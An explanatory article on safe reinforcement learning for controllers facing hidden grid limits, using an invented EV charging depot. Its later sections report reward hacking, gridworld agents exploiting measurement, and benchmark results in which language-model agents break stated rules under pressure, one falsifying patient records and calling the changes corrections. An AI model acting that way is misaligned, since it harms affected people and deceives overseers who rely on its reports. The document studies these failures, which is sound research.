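# Learned controllers that respect external constraints they cannot fully observe

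## What part of a limit can be hidden from a controller?

A learned controller is a program that repeatedly chooses actions by a rule learned from data or by trial and error. Such programs charge vehicles, schedule work in data centres and steer cars. Many operate within limits set by somebody else: a grid operator caps the power a site may draw, a contract penalises exceeding the cap, or a traffic law sets a maximum speed. These limits apply whatever the designers told the controller to optimise. The controller may be unable to observe part of a limit because the site lacks a meter, nobody announced the number, or the other party keeps the calculation behind it private. Research on this problem belongs mostly to safe reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score while keeping within constraints. Much of that field's vocabulary takes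 the limit as given, so this section starts with a fully visible limit and then hides parts of it.

### A charging depot as a decision problem

A depot might charge delivery vans overnight through a transformer it shares with some households and a bakery. On most days the transformer may carry 100 kW in total, but on some days the grid operator lowers this limit to 70 kW. A learned controller sets each van's charging power every 15 minutes.

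The depot is invented, and it is unusual in sharing a transformer. *Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that dedicated depots have their own transformers, whereas public chargers share theirs with households. Apart from being public, one of the paper's simulated sites closely resembles the depot. Its 20 charging ports share a 42 kW transformer with household load. During demand-response events, when the operator wants customers to cut consumption, the limit drops to a minimum of between 20.4 and 38.0 kW.

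The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Its *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next: how full each van is, when it leaves, what the households and the bakery draw, and which limit applies. The *action* is the set of charging powers for the next quarter of an hour. Each action is followed by a *reward*, a number that the designer wants to be large, which here might be the energy delivered to the vans minus the cost of the electricity. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action from the information it has. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

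The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the *cost signal*, which measures how far a step has broken a constraint. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues take the transformer's loading minus its limit, count it as zero when it is negative, and multiply by the length of the interval. If the depot's transformer carries 90 kW for a quarter of an hour while the limit is 70 kW, the cost of that step is 20 × ¼ = 5 kWh. The *threshold* d is the value that the accumulated cost may not exceed, and the whole problem fits in one line:

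maximise over policies π:  E[Σₜ rₜ]  subject to  E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the cost at step t, the sums run over the day, and E is the average over everything random, such as late vans or a cold evening. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) gives essentially this formula. It explains that cost is kept separate from reward because a single score that strikes the right balance between performance and safety is hard to design. A constraint can also apply to every step instead of to the day's average, as in the "state-wise" version described in *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024).

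For the depot, "threshold" will mean the kilowatt figure, 100 or 70 kW. If the designer constrains the loading itself at every step, d is that figure. The designer can describe the same depot by using the overload as the cost, in which case d is zero and the kilowatt figure is part of the cost function. The designer can then be certain that d = 0 while the controller still lacks the one number it needs.

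### From states to observations

An MDP policy takes the true state as its input, which is a demanding requirement for a real depot. *Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation* (2026) includes the load of the transformer's other customers in the state. This assumption makes compliance simple to check, because the permitted actions are only those charging powers that, added to the other load, stay within the transformer's limit.

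A controller that cannot measure the neighbours' load, or is not told today's limit, has to work from *observations*, which are readings that carry partial information about the state. The CMDP then becomes a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP). *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of this process. The controller acts, and a reward and a cost follow. The state then changes out of sight, and a new observation arrives with a probability that depends on the new state. The aim is the same as in the CMDP, but fewer policies are available because the controller can use only the history of its observations and actions. A single observation seldom identifies the state, so the best policy may depend on the entire history, which grows with every step.

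A *belief* condenses that history. It is the probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed so far, and Bayes' rule updates it. In the notation of *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), lightly adapted to a finite list of states, the new belief b′ follows from the old belief b, the action a and the new observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

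T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation in the new state. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to one.

For the depot, suppose that only the limit is hidden and that the controller gives 70 kW a probability of 0.10. In past records, a 100 kW limit drops to 70 kW in the next 15 minutes with probability 0.05, and a 70 kW limit stays there with probability 0.75. Before any new reading, the probability of 70 kW is therefore 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.12. The voltmeter at the depot's connection then reads low, which happens in 60% of intervals when the limit is 70 kW and 15% of intervals when it is 100 kW. A low reading occurs together with a 70 kW limit with probability 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.072, and with a 100 kW limit with probability 0.88 × 0.15 = 0.132. The updated probability of 70 kW is therefore 0.072 / (0.072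 + 0.132), or about 0.35. A normal reading would have lowered the probability from 0.12 to about 0.06.

The conventional next step is to average the overload over the controller's belief about the limit. If the transformer is carrying 90 kW, the expected overload is 0.35 × 20, or roughly 7 kW. On any given day, though, the actual overload is 20 kW if the operator has lowered the limit and zero otherwise. What a controller can guarantee from this average is a separate and difficult question.

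The update also required knowing the possible limits, the rates at which the operator changes them, how the voltmeter behaves and, for the last step, what counts as an overload. A belief deals with an unknown value inside a known model, but some of the information missing at the depot is of a different kind.

### Four things that can stay out of view

The limit applies to the transformer's total load, but the depot's meter covers only the vans. If the vans draw 60 kW and the neighbours draw between 20 and 45 kW, the total is between 80 and 105 kW. The controller can know for certain that today's limit is 100 kW and still not know whether it is complying, because part of the *state* is hidden. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues' simulator gives the policy the other customers' exact load for the current interval, but not the vehicles' battery capacities, departure times, charge on arrival or future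 arrivals. The policy's only direct indication of how full a battery is comes from the charger's status, which shows whether the port is empty, has a vehicle taking power or has a vehicle taking none.

The controller may instead know the loading but not the *threshold*. For example, it may read 90 kW without knowing whether today's limit is 100 kW or 70 kW. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (Sajedi-Hosseini et al., 2026) explains that EV2Gym, the charging simulator it uses, includes two mechanisms: background load uses up part of a transformer's capacity, and demand-response events temporarily reduce that capacity. An extra 30 kW drawn by the bakery's ovens and a 30 kW cut in the limit leave the same room for charging the vans. However, the ovens' load shows up in currents and voltages, while a limit changed in the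 operator's control room leaves no physical trace until someone sends the new figure.

In the textbook CMDP, the threshold is a constant, specified in advance and known to the controller. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) contrasts this with "stochastic thresholds", where the controller gets random samples of the threshold but does not know its mean. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, motivate that setting with the examples of a self-driving car entering a country with different traffic laws and the dosing of a new drug. One can often turn a hidden threshold into a hidden state mathematically by adding the limit to the state variables, as Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues do and as in the belief update above. The distinction still matters in practice because the operator knows the threshold and could tell the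 controller, while nobody may have an exact figure for the neighbours' load.

The third gap concerns the rule that decides what counts as a violation. Suppose the depot's contract sets a limit of 70 kW during a restriction but does not state how the operator measures the load. In one quarter of an hour the transformer carries 110 kW for three minutes and 60 kW for the other twelve, which averages 70 kW. An operator who bills by quarter-hour averages would find no violation, while one who uses the highest instantaneous value would find a large one. If the established practice is to use averages, and nobody wrote it down, the cost function is hidden from the controller even when it has perfect readings of the loading and the threshold. The physical limit is not exact either. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues note that transformer loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, depending on how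 warm the unit already is, so their own measure of overload is only a proxy for thermal stress. Unwritten rules are common enough that a line of research, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is devoted to recovering them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring the implicit constraints that experts follow from records of what the experts did.

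Finally, the other party's *decision process* can be hidden. The depot may know tonight's limit, the loading and the billing rule, but not whether the operator will lower the limit at six tomorrow. The operator might cut the depot first because one order frees 30 kW, or it might cut customers in turn. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (Lu and Xu, 2026) details what each side knows when the customer is much larger, a data centre that the transmission grid operator may curtail (cut back) when the network is under stress. The data centre knows how much of its requested power the operator accepted, how much the operator cut, the electricity price and total demand on the system. It does not know the layout of the network, the capacity of the lines, the margin the operator allows for uncertain demand, the planned output of the power stations, or what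 the operator is trying to optimise. The operator knows nothing about the data centre except how much power it requests and the size of its connection.

Hiding how a limit is decided harms the belief update more than hiding a number does. The example treated the rate of new restrictions as fixed at 0.05 per quarter of an hour, whatever the depot did. In Lu and Xu's protocol, the cut depends on network conditions and the size of the request, so the customer's own action changes the odds of a restriction. The formula allows for this, since T may depend on a, but the depot cannot derive that dependence from first principles.

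### Which signals get through, and when

Local voltage is the easiest signal to obtain, and it is a physical measurement rather than information from the operator. Heavy load lowers it. *Voltage-Feedback Backoff and Restoration for Priority-Based EV Charging Control* (Alsulayhim and Lu, 2026) simulates a feeder in which about 90 cars charging at once near seven in the evening bring one point of the network down to 0.907 of its nominal voltage, below the lower limit of 0.95. The paper's central controller has readings from several critical points, while the depot has only one, from its own connection, where its own vans help to lower the voltage. Voltage is therefore evidence about loading. It is evidence about the threshold only to the extent that the operator tends to lower limits when the network is strained, which is why the low reading in the example moved the belief only to 0.35.

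When a curtailment order includes a figure, the controller knows the threshold for as long as the order runs, but not why the operator issued it or when the next one will come. If no order arrives over a reliable link, the threshold is 100 kW. When the link sometimes fails, the controller can infer little from the absence of an order, because one may have been sent and lost.

A penalty on the bill is the only one of these signals that gives direct evidence of the rule, because it shows what the operator treated as a violation. It is also the least specific. A monthly bill covers about 2,900 quarter-hours, and a lump sum does not show which of them contained violations. It also does not show whether the cause was an underestimate of the bakery's load, a missed restriction or a misread contract.

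The behaviour of others can supply some of the missing information. If the bus garage down the road stops charging at half past five every winter weekday, it may be following a restriction the depot doesn't know about, but it may just as easily be avoiding an expensive tariff. The inference Liu and colleagues describe assumes that the experts in the records were obeying the constraint.

How useful this information is depends on when the controller receives it. The policy of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues receives the current limit and the lowest limit announced for a period ahead, so it can charge the vans before a restriction begins. In Zuo and He's setting, the controller acts first and then receives a sample of the threshold that applied. Alsulayhim and Lu's controller also measures voltages after its commands have taken effect, so it detects an undervoltage only after causing or failing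 to prevent it. In Lu and Xu's data centre, the operator answers each request before the power flows, so an excessive request leads to lost computing time rather than a network overload.

Training can use signals that the finished controller never receives. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues use each vehicle's charge at departure to calculate training costs and to evaluate the policy, but not as an input to the policy. Similarly, Zaccaria and colleagues use costs for learning, while the policy acts only on observations and past actions. At the depot, a simulator can therefore measure every overload to the kilowatt during training, even if the finished controller will operate behind a transformer that has no meter. A signal may also arrive later in deployment than in training. A simulator provides the household load for the current quarter-hour, whereas a real meter may provide the figure for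 the previous one. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues include this substitution among their robustness tests.

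## How does an imposed limit differ from a wrong objective?

An imposed limit is one set by somebody other than the controller's designer. A controller can exceed it because nobody sent the current figure. It can also exceed the limit when it has the current figure, either because doing so earns more reward or because the designer wrote a reward for the wrong thing, a fault known as objective misspecification. The transformer's load may look the same in each case, but the fixes are different. Better information prevents an overload only if the controller would have acted differently on receiving it.

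### One overload, three causes

At six in the evening the depot's neighbours draw 30 kW and the limit is 70 kW. Four nearly empty vans draw 10 kW each, which brings the transformer's load to 70 kW. Five more vans are nearly full. If the controller requests 10 kW for each, their batteries accept only 4 kW each, so the 50 kW request adds 20 kW of load. The transformer then carries 90 kW for 15 minutes, an overload of 5 kWh.

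The designer values charging at €0.30 per kWh and subtracts €0.40 for each kWh of overload. The €0.40 is a price on violations, which training multiplies by the cost signal and subtracts from the reward. The controller should not top up the five vans, since doing so earns 5 × 0.30 = €1.50 and costs 5 × 0.40 = €2.00. It could still end up charging them in three ways.

Suppose the software calculates the reward from the energy requested instead of the energy delivered. The five requests come to 12.5 kWh and earn €3.75, more than the €2.00 penalty. The limit and the penalty are correct, but the reward is based on the wrong quantity. The fix is to meter the energy that reaches the batteries and base the reward on that.

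Now suppose the reward counts delivered energy, but the five vans have an extra round to drive and each kWh is worth €0.60 tonight. Charging them earns €3.00 and incurs the same €2.00 penalty. That value may be accurate, because a missed round is expensive. But the reward lets the depot buy extra capacity at €0.40 per kWh, which the operator never offered to sell. The designer has to make the limit binding, by raising the penalty or blocking the action, and accept that some vans will leave with less charge.

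In the last case energy is worth €0.30 again, but the operator lowered the limit from 100 kW to 70 kW at ten to six and no signal reached the depot. The controller compares 90 kW with 100 kW, calculates no penalty and takes the €1.50. With the correct limit, it would have calculated a loss of €0.50 and held back. The remedy is to get the message to the controller or, failing that, to set a safety margin below the last limit it received.

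| Cause of the overload | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Repair | Does sending the true limit help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward counts energy requested | €3.75 | €2.00 | Count energy delivered | No, the controller has it |
| Breaking a known limit pays | €3.00 | €2.00 | Make the limit binding | No, the controller has it |
| Limit fell without a signal | €1.50 | €0 | Send the new limit or keep a margin | Yes |

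A higher price on violations stops the profitable breach once it exceeds €0.60 per kWh. It has no effect on the unannounced cut if the controller gives the 100 kW limit a probability of 1, because the expected overload is then zero. If the controller gives 70 kW a probability of 0.35, as it did after the low voltage reading in the earlier example, the expected overload is 1.75 kWh, and a price above about €0.86 per kWh stops it from drawing 90 kW. It would then hold back on every such evening, although it estimates that 90 kW is allowed on 65 in 100 of them.

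With the reward for requested energy, a price above €0.75 also prevents this overload, but the reward is still wrong. Suppose the designer then blocks any load above 70 kW, which leaves 40 kW for the vans. The controller gets credit for 10 kW when it charges a nearly full van, though the van draws only 4 kW. It therefore charges all five nearly full vans first, then two of the empty ones, and leaves the other two waiting. The transformer carries exactly 70 kW, which is within the limit.

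Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward without doing what the designer wanted. Singha proposes training several estimators of an action's value, collecting ratings of it from several people, and discounting the reward where the estimators or the raters disagree among themselves. In tests with simulated raters, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest. It would not help much at the depot, where the software records every request exactly and the estimators could all agree on the wrong quantity. Singha also assumes that any constraints are well specified, so the method does not correct errors in the limit itself.

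### Why keep the limit out of the reward?

For a single evening with known prices, the profitable breach can fairly be described as the result of a wrong objective, in which the designer wrote €0.40 where a larger number belonged. But Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for specifying safety separately from task performance. Their first reason is that a designer cannot determine before training which weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. Their second reason is that a fixed weight does not address violations during training, even if the final policy is safe. With a constraint, the designer states the requirement itself and leaves the algorithm to find a weight that meets it.

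OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) introduced a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Over 18 tasks, Ray and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm, whose reward contained no information about the hazards, with a version that added a penalty for violations and adjusted its size during training. With the penalty, average violations above the allowed threshold fell to 2.6% of the standard algorithm's level, but return also fell, to 24%. Avoiding the hazards meant giving up much of the reward in these tasks, so training a controller only to maximise reward would favour ignoring them.

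Finding the weights by hand gets much harder as requirements accumulate. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement. When the marker requirement was the only one, all seven runs met it. When the lava requirement was added, only two of 49 runs met both and also performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 runs did.

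Roy and colleagues propose that designers specify the frequency of a behaviour directly. The cost is 1 whenever the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of time the behaviour occurs, and the threshold is a percentage that designers can understand. This would suit some limits better than others. At the depot, a 1% threshold on overloaded intervals would permit about 29 of the 2,900 quarter-hours in a month, and an excess of 1 kW would count the same as one of 40 kW.

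The game's constraints also remain its designers' own preferences. If they find the character too cautious, they can let it walk on lava 5% of the time. A requirement written as a constraint is an imposed limit only if the designer has no authority to change it, as with the depot's 70 kW limit.

### Specification problems and robustness problems

An older classification, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), divides failures by comparing the reward the agent receives with the score the designer cares about. Each of the paper's worlds, which are at most ten by ten squares, has a reward function that the agent observes and a performance function that it does not. If the two functions differ, the paper calls the task a specification problem. If they are identical and something else makes good performance difficult, such as a change in the surroundings, it calls the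 task a robustness problem.

The depot's reward for requested energy is clearly a specification problem. The profitable breach is also one if the performance function treats the limit as binding, because the reward then favours an action that the performance function penalizes. The classification groups these two cases together, although they need different fixes. The unannounced cut looks more like a robustness problem, because the reward correctly subtracts the overload but the controller lacks the information to avoid it.

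Leike and colleagues suggest that safety research should give specification problems priority over robustness problems. A more robust agent would usually collect more reward, so training pushes towards solving robustness problems, but a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it. Training pushes a controller to respect a hidden limit, however, only if the overload eventually lowers the reward, for example through a penalty on the bill. If nobody meters the transformer and no bill arrives, the violation does not affect the reward the depot observes, and the controller can repeat it indefinitely.

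The same hazard can be a robustness problem or a specification problem, depending on how it is scored. In the "whisky and gold" world, an agent can pick up a flask worth 5 points on its way to the goal, after which about 90% of its actions are random. Leike and colleagues class this as a robustness problem because the random actions already reduce the agent's reward, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) does the same. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) instead deducts the 5 points in the hidden score, which makes it a specification problem because the reward and the hidden score now differ.

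The original experiments also tested whether giving an agent information about a limit is enough to make the agent respect it. In "island navigation", the agent has to reach a goal without touching water, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, because neither had any mechanism for using the distance. A depot that sends the limit to a controller built only to maximise reward could expect a similar result.

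In another world, the bridge across a lava lake moves by one square between training and testing. A successful run earns 50 points minus one per step, but the two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the altered layout. This experiment shows that a policy can fail to adapt even to a change it can observe. The depot's controller has a different problem, because it cannot observe the new limit.

### Omitted terms and misstated limits

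The distinction between a wrong objective and an imposed limit is less clear once we ask why objectives go wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who values L attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only J of them (J < L). The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any attribute in the agent's objective raises the agent's score.

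Their first theorem states that if the agent's optimisation settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

In one example, the designer of a system that recommends content values the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, weighted equally, and each attribute has a floor of zero, the system gives about 7.07 to each of those two and nothing to the others. The total is then about 14.1. A second theorem shows when losses can be unlimited.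 Suppose that, for any given level of utility, the feasible states that give the person at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Optimisation can then push the person's utility below any chosen level if the floor for an omitted attribute is low enough.

Spare capacity on the transformer is an omitted attribute if the depot's reward mentions only energy. An imposed limit then acts as a floor on spare capacity. It caps how much the controller can use but gives it no reason to use less. On a busy evening with a 100 kW limit, the controller runs the transformer at 100 kW. If the operator lowers the limit by 30 kW without a signal, the transformer is overloaded by the full 30 kW. Optimisation makes an error in the limit more dangerous because it removes the slack that would have absorbed the error. However, the theorem assumes that more of a mentioned attribute can always raise the score.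 This stops being true once every van is full, so quiet nights would still leave some slack.

Even the "correct" reward in the worked example, which is for delivered energy, omits the company's need to have all its vans ready to leave. Charging the four empty vans delivers 10 kWh in a quarter of an hour, and so does charging the five nearly full vans and two of the empty ones, so the reward rates the two plans equally. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that such gaps are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and compare them to gaps in contracts. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People leave terms out because they cannot foresee every case, because drafting takes effort, or because a court could not verify the facts. Some also leave gaps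 on purpose, expecting to renegotiate later or to let a third party decide.

Contracts between people work despite these gaps because law and custom supply many of the missing terms. A manager who asks an employee to have the vans ready by six doesn't need to add that the employee should respect the grid limit. A learned controller lacks this background unless somebody builds it in. On this view, an imposed limit is one of the terms missing from the reward, so it differs less from a wrong objective. It is still unusually easy to deal with, because another party has already chosen the figure and could send it.

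That party's own rule may also be incomplete. The depot contract, for example, does not say how the operator measures the load. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constrained learning only relocates the problem, because a designer who can write a bad reward can also write a bad cost function. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they do rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks more easily than goals, since a rule against striking people, for example, applies whatever a robot is building. The conjecture is plausible for the depot, where the 70 kW limit would still apply if the company replaced its vans with electric ovens, but they do not test it. Roy and colleagues add that an arbitrary cost function can itself produce unforeseen behaviour, and that thresholds are hard to choose by intuition.

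A learner can exploit the measurement of a cost as well as that of a reward. In one of Leike and colleagues' worlds, the reward counts the tomato plants that appear watered, and one square makes every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use that square instead of watering the plants. At the depot, a cost signal based on quarter-hour averages would miss short peaks. If the operator's limit applies to every instant, the controller has trained on the wrong cost, and restating the 70 kW limit would not help.

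### Known limits under pressure from a target

Language-model agents provide the most direct recent evidence that controllers break limits they have been told about. These agents receive a goal and rules in words, then choose a series of actions, such as running programs or booking travel. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) distinguish this failure from reward hacking. The rules and the goal can both be clear, but the agent breaks the rules when it cannot reach the goal within them. One of their tasks forbids air travel but requires an arrival time that only a flight can meet, so the correct response is to refuse and explain why.

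Jiang and Tang measured adherence as the average share of applicable constraints that an agent satisfied at each step. GPT-4o's adherence fell from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, while the share of tasks in which it reached the goal rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell further, from 0.692 to 0.468, but its success rate also fell, so breaking more rules did not always lead to more success. Both models violated many constraints even under low pressure, so pressure accounts for only part of the violations.

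They also tried stating the constraints prominently and repeatedly in the agents' instructions. Under high pressure, this raised the adherence of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, from 0.328 to 0.409, but it did not help GPT-4o, whose adherence went from 0.545 to 0.511.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that varies how strongly the instructions press for a result. In each of its 40 scenarios, an agent works with files and programs on an isolated computer. The agent's standing instructions set out a role and ethical, legal or safety constraints, and its task has a performance target that is hard or impossible to reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify.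 One model falsified the medical records of the other 25 and described the changes as corrections.

Each scenario has two versions with the same files and rules. The "mandated" version orders the agent to achieve the target, while the "incentivized" version only states what is at stake. Four language models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as an intentional violation. Models' scores for their own runs are excluded.

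Across the twelve models in the benchmark's 2026 revision, the share of runs with such violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models reached at least 25%. Among the 473 pairs in which both versions ran properly, agents committed violations in 159 of the mandated runs and 139 of the incentivized ones, so dropping the direct order reduced violations by only about one-eighth. Newer models were not reliably better. Li and colleagues compared nine of them with their predecessors and found lower rates in five and higher rates in four, including a rise from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5.

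Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own violating runs, each of the eleven models with such runs recognised between 60.9% and 95.7% of them as unethical. These figures do not establish deliberate disobedience, because a model can recognise a breach afterwards even if that knowledge played no part in its choice. But they make it unlikely that explaining the rules better would prevent most of the violations.

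The rates do not carry over to other settings. Li and colleagues designed the scenarios as a stress test, used a single agent set-up, and had no humans check the judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.7's observed failure rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 8.8% on scenarios of this kind. Behaviour also varied sharply between similar tasks. Agents preparing a journal submission committed violations in 66.7% of runs, against 4.5% for agents doing nearly the same statistical work for a grant renewal. A charging controller trained on numbers, with no written instructions about urgency, could behave differently. For language-model agents, Li and colleagues recommend training them to use constraints to rule out strategies during planning, instead of weighing constraints as penalties against the reward. Their experiment did not test this approach, which resembles the repair for the depot's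 profitable breach.

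## How are grid and contract limits written as constraints?

To write a 100 kW limit as a constraint, the designer has to know whether it applies to every hour or to an average, whether small or rare excesses matter, and whether today's peak affects the rest of the month's bill. Suppose the depot's transformer carries 120 kW for three hours of the day and no more than 100 kW for the other 21. The load is over 100 kW in 12.5% of the hours, and the excess totals 3 × 20 = 60 kWh. The depot has broken a strict hourly limit, but it may have complied with a limit on the average or one that allows some excess.

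| Form of limit | Figure for the day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 kWh of excess a day | 60 kWh | Met |
| At most 5% of hours above 100 kW | 12.5% | Broken |
| No hour above 100 kW | 3 hours | Broken |
| Charge on the month's highest hour | 120 kW | Sets the charge, unless another hour is higher |

### Averages, probabilities and bad days

The budget of 80 kWh is the standard CMDP constraint, with the hourly excess as the cost:

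E[Σₜ cₜ] ≤ 80 kWh

E averages over all the days a policy might produce, so a single day can neither meet nor break this budget. If every day were like the one above, the average excess would be 60 kWh and the policy would comply. It would also comply if nine days in ten had no excess and the tenth had 600 kWh, which means running 25 kW over the limit around the clock. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven forms of constraint and count this one among the most popular. They attribute this to the constrained quantity adding up over time just as rewards do, which suits training with a penalty on violations.

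A cap on how often violations happen can mean two things. The 5% cap in the table applies to the share of hours. If Lₜ is the transformer's load in hour t, and 1{Lₜ > 100} equals 1 when the load is over the limit and 0 otherwise, the cap is:

E[(1/24) Σₜ 1{Lₜ > 100}] ≤ 0.05

This allows an average of 1.2 overloaded hours a day. A *joint chance constraint* instead caps the probability that a day contains any overload at all:

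P(Lₜ > 100 in at least one hour of the day) ≤ 0.05

A joint chance constraint counts a day with one overloaded hour the same as a day with three. Wachi and colleagues note that this form is hard to solve directly, so researchers often replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to handle. The probability of at least one overload can never exceed the expected number of overloaded hours, so keeping that expected number below 0.05 a day keeps the share of days with an overload below 5%. The stricter condition also rules out some policies that satisfy the original constraint. For example, if overloads always last three hours and occur on 4% of days, the policy satisfies the joint chance constraint but fails the stricter condition because the expected number is 0.12.

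*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same idea into the cost signal. With a tolerated probability δ and n steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/n and each safe step has a cost of −δ/n. The total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, and keeping its average at or below zero guarantees the probability cap. For the depot, an overloaded hour would have a cost of about 0.998 and every other hour about −0.002. The guarantee is exact only if later costs count as much as earlier ones. Many learning algorithms discount later costs, which allows a small violation of the cap unless the designer tightens the constraint.

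Both caps ignore the size of an overload. Averages include it but can hide a few very bad days. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst outcomes only, or, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) defines it, the expected value of the tail of the distribution. Quessongo, Gebbran and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Fair Multi-Period Dynamic Operating Envelopes under Uncertainty*, use this formula for a loss X:

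CVaR_α(X) = min over η of { η + E[max(X − η, 0)] / (1 − α) }

With α = 0.90, the CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of days. Suppose that out of 20 equally likely days at the depot, 18 have no excess, one has 60 kWh and one has 200 kWh. The average over all 20 is 13 kWh, far below the budget of 80 kWh. The worst 10% is the two bad days, which average 130 kWh. Setting η = 60 in the formula gives the same answer, since 60 + 7/0.1 = 130. This policy would violate a limit of 80 kWh on the CVaR.

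### Every hour, and hours that depend on earlier ones

If the operator allows no violations, the constraint applies separately to every hour and has to hold with probability 1:

P(Lₜ ≤ dₜ) = 1 for every hour t

The threshold dₜ has a time index because it can change, for example from 100 kW to 70 kW. Wachi and colleagues mention a car whose speed limit changes along the road. The constraint must hold with probability 1 because a limit on only the expected load in each hour would allow overloads. A depot whose transformer carried 120 kW on half of its evenings and 70 kW on the other half would comply with a 100 kW limit, because the average is 95 kW.

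A daily budget can also be strict. *Saute RL* (2022) requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget with probability 1, and describes this as much stronger than a limit on the average or on the CVaR. Under an 80 kWh budget, the depot's day with 60 kWh of excess would still be legal, but no day could exceed 80. The controller can follow such a rule by keeping track of the remaining budget z, which starts at 80 and falls with each overload:

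zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cₜ, with cₜ ≤ zₜ in every hour

After three hours at 120 kW, 20 kWh of the overload budget remain, enough for one more hour at that power. Wachi and colleagues track the remaining budget this way to prove that a cumulative limit is a special case of a per-step limit whose threshold changes. A controller with incomplete information may be unable to do this, because it must know the overload to subtract it. If a depot meters only its own vans, for example, its controller cannot calculate how much of the budget is left.

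A budget of zero is equivalent to the zero-violation rule, because an overload cost is never negative and can average zero only if overloads have probability zero. But Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for cumulative costs usually aim to comply once training has finished, while algorithms for per-step limits typically try to comply during training as well. They also warn that requiring constraints to hold with probability 1 usually reduces the reward.

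Some limits depend on what happened earlier. A moving average over k hours is the simplest case:

(Lₜ + Lₜ₋₁ + … + Lₜ₋ₖ₊₁) / k ≤ d

Suppose the depot's limit of 100 kW applies to a four-hour average, and the transformer carried 60 kW before the three hours at 120 kW. The average is 75 kW after the first of these hours, 90 kW after the second and 105 kW after the third, so the depot breaks the limit only in the third hour. In the fourth hour, the average stays at 105 kW even if the load drops back to 60 kW. To comply, the depot would have to bring the load down to 40 kW, which may be impossible if the neighbours alone draw 45 kW. The controller therefore needs the last three readings as well as the current load.

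A rule can also count consecutive hours. Quessongo and colleagues measure how often a point on the network stays outside its voltage range for at least three hours in a row, to separate isolated spikes from sustained stress. If the depot applied a similar test to its load, three overloaded hours would fail only if they were consecutive, even though the total excess would be 60 kWh either way.

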